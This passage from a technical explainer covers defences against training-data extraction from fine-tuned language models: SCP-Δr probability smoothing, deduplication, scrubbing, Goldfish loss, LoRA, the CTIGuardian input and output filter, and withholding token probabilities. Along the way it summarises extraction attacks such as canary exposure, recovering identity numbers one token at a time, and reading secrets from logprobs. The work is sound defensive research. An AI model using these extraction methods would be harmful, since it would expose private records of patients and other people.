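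Some of the accuracy loss that people blame on private training can come from fine-tuning itself. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), a small Qwen3 model got 57.4% of clinical knowledge questions right before fine-tuning on medical text and 26.8% afterwards. Private training added to the losses but was not the main cause.

### Smoothing the output towards the base model

Differential privacy protects the training data even if the company publishes the model's weights. Most companies publish only the model's output, so a defence that protects the output alone could be enough. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) proposes one called SCP-Δr. The company splits its data in half, fine-tunes one model on each half and combines their predictions for every token. If a secret is in only one half, fine-tuning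 on the other half should not make the secret more likely.

An older rule, developed for copyright protection, gives each token the lower of the probabilities that two models assign it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Segal and colleagues show its weakness with a vocabulary of ten tokens. One model has memorised a token and gives it a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The second model gives every token 0.1.

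| Prediction | Memorised token | Each other token |
|---|---|---|
| Model that saw the secret | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Model that did not | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Combined, older rule | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Combined, relative probabilities | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The lower values are 0.1 for the memorised token and 0.01 for each of the other nine, which add up to 0.19. Rescaling raises the memorised token from 0.1 to 0.53, so it still stands out. This happens because the spike in the first model pushed down the probabilities of all the other tokens, and the older rule keeps those low values.

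Using relative probabilities corrects for this. The rule first divides each model's probabilities by their geometric mean, which is 0.0157 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. The first model's values become 58 for the memorised token and 0.64 for each of the others, while the second model's all become 1. The rule then takes the lower of the two models' values for each token, which is 1 for the memorised token and 0.64 for each of the others. After rescaling, the memorised token has a probability of only 0.15.

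That last step comes from earlier work by the same researchers. SCP-Δr adds smoothing. In a real vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single spike hardly changes the geometric mean, so using relative probabilities would almost erase the spike if no other token's probability changed. But fine-tuning slightly changes the probability of nearly every token. SCP-Δr therefore keeps each model's values for only the ten tokens that account for most of the change from the base model. It gives all other tokens the base model's relative values, then combines the two models as before.

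### What Segal and colleagues prove

The central result is that the combined model never gives a token more than e^k times the relative probability that either smoothed model gives it. On a set of mathematics abstracts, k was below 0.004 for 99% of prompts, which allows an increase of about 0.4%. Without smoothing, k was 0.98, a factor of about 2.7. The older rule had a k of 11.6, a factor of more than 100,000, though for ordinary probabilities, not relative ones.

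Expressing the limit in ordinary probabilities introduces another factor, which depends on how sharply peaked the combined prediction is. Segal and colleagues expect this factor to be small for most prompts and measured the resulting limits, but they did not prove that it is always small. The limit also applies to one token at a time, and the factors multiply over a long secret.

The proof puts no restriction on how the attacker searches. It does need several other things to hold:

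- At least one of the two models must never have trained on the secret or on anything equivalent to it.
- Every token must have a probability of at least e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, which the software can enforce.
- The attacker must see only the combined output, because either model on its own may still contain secrets.

The result can be read as a limit on extraction if one also accepts Segal and colleagues' argument that the best way to judge a candidate is to compare its probability with the probability it gets from a similar model that never saw the secret. Earlier work proved this for membership inference under idealised conditions, which extraction does not always meet.

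### Attacks and costs

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,000 examples in each half. In most tests they made 50 passes through the data to encourage memorisation. They planted three copies of each canary, made of three random words, in the mathematics abstracts, and trained those models for five passes. A separate dataset paired invented names with ten-digit identity numbers, which the attacker tried to extract one token at a time. In the last test, the attacker had the true start of a training text and predicted its next token.

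| Model | Mean canary exposure | Identity numbers recovered | Next token right, training text | Next token right, new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 28 | 73% | 84% | 47% |
| Combined, older rule | 8.8 | 15% | 69% | 50% |
| Combined, relative probabilities | 3.6 | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| SCP-Δr | 1.4 | under 0.1% | 46% | 50% |

(The last two columns come from different tests, so they are comparable only from row to row.)

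The protected model's exposure of 1.4 matches what the unprotected model gave for canaries it had never seen, so an attacker could learn practically nothing about the training canaries from the protected model. Ordinary text was harder to protect. The attacker still predicted 46% of tokens in the training abstracts, compared with 38% in the same test on abstracts that the unprotected model had not seen. Smoothing added little protection because common words are often among the ten tokens it leaves unchanged.

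The choice of base model matters for the same reason. When the researchers replaced the base model with a fixed average prediction that ignored the prompt, 5% of the identity numbers leaked. An average prediction gives digits a low probability, so the rise in their probability after fine-tuning looks important, and the smoothing tends to leave it unchanged.

Segal and colleagues found that smoothing caused no loss of quality. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, went from 45.83% to 45.75%, and a score for following instructions went from 31.42% to 31.61%. But the table above compares smoothing with a model that trained on half the data and overfitted badly. A careful company would otherwise train one model on all its data and stop early, and the experiments don't measure what it would lose by switching to smoothing.

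Each token also requires predictions from the base model and both fine-tuned models. These can run at the same time, and the researchers expect only a modest delay. Training the two fine-tuned models takes about as much computation as before, since each is trained on half the data.

### When the secret is in both halves

If both models have memorised a token and give it a probability of 0.91, taking the lower value still gives 0.91. The combined model stays close to both, as proved, but still repeats the secret. Smoothing would not help, because a memorised token is likely to be among the ten it keeps.

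A repeated secret will often end up in both halves if the company splits its records at random. The chance is 50% for a secret in two records and 1 − 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.8%, for a secret in ten. Repetition therefore undermines this guarantee too, and more abruptly than it weakens differential privacy.

The experiments avoided the problem by putting all the copies of a canary in the same half. Segal and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar method kept its protection when up to a third of the data overlapped. This is only limited reassurance, because their attack recovered 34% of the identity numbers when that method was used without any overlap. They suggest putting similar examples in the same half. A hospital could do this by sorting its records by patient before splitting them, but it would still have to notice when one patient's details appear in another's file.

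### Cleaning the data and changing the loss

Removing duplicates strengthens both guarantees by lowering the number of records that share a secret. But it usually works on whole documents or long passages, so it would miss an account number quoted in ten different emails. Some repetition is also useful. Batan Arachchige and colleagues kept repeated port numbers and software versions in their reports on cyberattacks because the model needs them. Removing duplicates also leaves one copy of each record, which is often enough for a fine-tuned model to memorise a phone number.

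Scrubbing protects only what the scrubber recognises, and it did worst on locations in the medical and legal chats. Reports on cyberattacks are also hard to scrub, because their writers often disguise addresses, for instance by writing "[at]" for the @ sign, and each new disguise needs a new rule.

Besides masking users' questions, a company can use Goldfish loss, which excludes randomly chosen tokens throughout the text from the loss. According to Segal and colleagues, it reduces word-for-word memorisation but has no formal guarantee. In the door code example, suppose the loss never includes the third digit, and the model learns each of the others with a probability of 0.9. The model then produces the whole code with a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.07, instead of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. When the model reproduces a long passage, it departs from the original at the first excluded token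 it guesses wrongly. A short code is less safe, because an attacker who knows three of its digits has only ten codes to try.

Researchers disagree about whether LoRA, the lighter form of fine-tuning, protects data. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) tested several families of open models and concluded that LoRA reduces the risk about as much as private training. But when Segal and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA on their dataset of identity numbers, the attacker extracted an average of 9.8 of the ten digits. The training format may explain part of the difference. Segal and colleagues found that models trained with LoRA memorised far less when many examples were joined into one long text, so they trained on short texts instead. LoRA takes less compute and may help protect data, but it does not replace a tested defence.

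### Filtering questions and answers

A filter checks the text going into or out of a model without changing the model itself. Batan Arachchige and colleagues built one, CTIGuardian, for their two models fine-tuned on reports about cyberattacks. A second language model checks whether a request is for private details, including indirect requests such as an unfinished address. It refuses those and passes the rest to the fine-tuned model. The second model then rewrites the answer to leave out any addresses, port numbers, domain names or software versions. A few worked examples in its instructions replace retraining.

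The table shows the share of sensitive items in the training data that leaked before and after, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the filter.

| Item | Vulnerability model, before | Vulnerability model, after | Attack-technique model, before | Attack-technique model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | 13.54% | 0% | 12.15% | 0% |
| Email addresses | 13.64% | 0% | 12.90% | 0% |
| Domain names | 15.5% | 0% | 21.92% | 1.37% |
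| Port numbers | 19.23% | 1.92% | 18.46% | 1.37% |
| Software versions | 19.35% | 6.67% | 20.43% | 5.38% |

When the researchers ran Presidio, the scrubbing program from the medical and legal study, on the same answers, it missed more than CTIGuardian did, especially port numbers and software versions. Presidio also replaces what it removes with a label such as "email address", so the attacker can see what kind of information was there. CTIGuardian rewrites the sentence so that the gap doesn't show.

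The rewriting step is essential because the check on requests makes mistakes. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 requests to each model, GPT-4o mini let through 10.4% of the intrusive requests to the vulnerability model and 4.3% of those to the other. It also blocked 1.6% of the harmless requests to the vulnerability model and 10.0% of those to the other.

These results come from the original attack's prefixes, which were not designed to get around a filter. The count also includes only exact matches, so it would miss an address that came out in a disguised form. The researchers found that the rewritten answers were 96% to 98% similar in meaning to the originals, but did not report whether the answers were still correct. CTIGuardian removes every port number and software version it detects, whether or not it is private, although security analysts often want this information.

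The filter adds an average of 2.3 seconds per request, which users of a chat window would notice. It also creates a privacy risk that the leakage figures don't include. GPT-4o mini runs on OpenAI's computers, so the company must send OpenAI its model's unfiltered answers, including any secrets. The company could run the open model Mistral 7B itself instead, but with that filter 7.7% of port numbers and 9.7% of software versions still leaked from the vulnerability model.

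### Hiding the probabilities

A text filter does not protect against an attacker who reads secrets from the token probabilities. An operator can stop returning these probabilities, or return only the highest few. Nearly every company that Li and colleagues checked in 2025 returned them or planned to, but users report that Google and OpenAI have since restricted access to them for newer models.

In July 2025, Google added a feature to its Vertex AI service that shows developers the probability of each chosen token and of its main alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). According to a user's report on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, Gemini 2.5 Flash still returns these probabilities, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not. Another user noticed that a newer Google interface has no setting for them.

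OpenAI's documentation still lists token probabilities as an optional output, but whether a request for them works depends on the model. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on the company's forum, one developer reports receiving the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that models in the GPT-5 series reject such requests with a message that reasoning models don't support them. The error messages they quote don't mention privacy. These are users' accounts of particular models, and providers change such settings without much notice.

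A company that runs an open model on its own computers decides for itself how many token probabilities to reveal. The attacks on code models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash showed that hiding all of them still leaves some secrets exposed, and that showing only the top 20 protects even less.

Withholding token probabilities also hurts honest developers, who use them to see how confident a model is and to build classifiers. One developer reports in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that a working classifier failed when Google's service began rejecting its requests. Companies that fine-tune a model through such a service also lose their best way of checking it for leaks, since exposure and the probability of extraction both depend on token probabilities. They can still sample text and search it for secrets, but that takes far more queries.
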